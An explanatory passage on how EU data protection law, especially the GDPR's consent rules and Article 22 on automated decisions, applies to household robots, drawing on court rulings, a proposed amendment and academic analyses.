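*Applicability of the GDPR on Personal Household Robots* (Gültekin Várkonyi, 2021) gives a clearer example, in which a fictional woman named Julia has early-onset Alzheimer's disease. Her robot, Robinsan, monitors her body and moods, and uses a monthly evaluation to decide which additional medicines to recommend or order. These decisions could seriously affect her health. Julia finds the repeated consent requests exhausting and hard to understand, and eventually approves them all without further thought.

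Gültekin Várkonyi's main objection would apply even if Julia read every request. A learning robot can find new uses for her data that nobody specified when she agreed, and consent isn't valid without a specific purpose. If the company asks her again when a new purpose appears, the robot may already have drawn its conclusion about her, in which case she can only approve further use of it. This is a serious problem for a purpose as vague as Robinsan's, which is to maintain and optimise people's well-being. It is less serious if the company asks to use her pulse and medical records to suggest changes to her medicines, and the robot uses them for nothing else.

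### Recent rulings and a proposed change

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 22 broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a person's credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. It also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object.

The ruling could matter for robots that assess their owners. Suppose a maker uses a robot's recordings to calculate how likely its owner is to fall, and sells the score to an insurer that relies on it heavily when setting her premium. The maker couldn't avoid Article 22 by saying that the insurer made the decision. Her agreement to have a robot in her home would hardly count as consent to this use.

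In 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to process her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. A maker that can't explain why its robot withholds medicine from one person and not another would struggle to meet this standard.

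In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Explicit consent would remain a separate exception. The existing text applies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments both approve the change. If they do, the maker of an autonomous robot could more easily argue that a buyer's contract requires automated decisions, so her explicit consent is unnecessary. The maker would still have to show that rationing her wine was necessary for a contract about household chores.

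### Who is responsible for data in the home

The GDPR doesn't apply to people who process data for purely personal or household activities, so an owner whose robot uses its camera to avoid tripping over her guests doesn't normally have to give them a privacy notice. *Data protection and Physical AI*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, stresses that this household exemption covers the buyer and not the maker. If a consumer robot sends recordings to the maker's servers, the maker usually decides why and how to use them, which makes it a data controller that has to obey the regulation.

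The exemption has limits even for the owner. Gültekin Várkonyi counts users among those who may share responsibility for a robot's data processing. In 2014, the Court of Justice ruled that a Czech man who had put up a camera after attacks on his house wasn't using it for a purely household activity, because it also filmed the public footpath. An owner whose robot records the street while taking out the rubbish could lose the exemption for the same reason. She might also lose it if she used the robot's recordings to check on her cleaner's work, since she would be acting partly as an employer.

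The maker doesn't always need consent to process personal data. CMS explains that the maker can process the data of a customer who signed the contract, as far as is necessary for the robot to work. For people nearby who can't realistically consent, the maker may rely on a legitimate interest that outweighs theirs. That can justify the robot looking at a guest to avoid her, but not keeping everything it sees. If the owner falls and doesn't respond, the robot may send a picture and her location to the emergency services to protect her life, but this doesn't justify filming her continuously beforehand. The maker needs a separate legal basis to train its next model on recordings from her home.

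Under this division of responsibility, Article 22 might bind nobody if a robot did all its processing in the home and the maker never received any data. The owner might be exempt, and the maker might not be a controller. Keeping the data in the home would be good for the owner's privacy, but she would then have no right under the regulation to contest a decision.

### What the owner must have known

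The legal scholar Naomi Lintvedt argues in *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) that researchers often discuss consent to robots without noticing that consent means different things in different areas of law. They concentrate on informational privacy, which concerns data, although a robot can also intrude on physical privacy by moving around someone's home and touching them. Lintvedt doubts that people can, in many cases, validly consent to AI-driven robots, because they can't understand what the robots can do. This seems too strong as a general claim, since people can agree to be lifted by a robot without understanding how it works. It is more plausible for data, where the law requires consent to be for specific purposes.

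The areas of law compare as follows:

| Area of law | What the owner must have known | Is "may act unexpectedly" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Implied assumption of risk | The particular danger, which she must also have appreciated | Rarely |
| A valid signed release | What the release covered, but not necessarily the particular danger | Possibly, if the wording is broad |
| European product liability | Nothing, though ignoring a known danger may count as fault | No |
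| Consent under the GDPR | Who would use her data and for which specific purposes | No |

Implied assumption of risk comes close to requiring understanding, because a court must determine what was in the owner's mind. The GDPR leans more towards disclosure. As Gültekin Várkonyi points out, the regulation requires information that an average person could understand, but it doesn't generally require a company to check that a particular customer has understood it. This is a serious weakness when the likely customers include people with dementia and others who need a different explanation.
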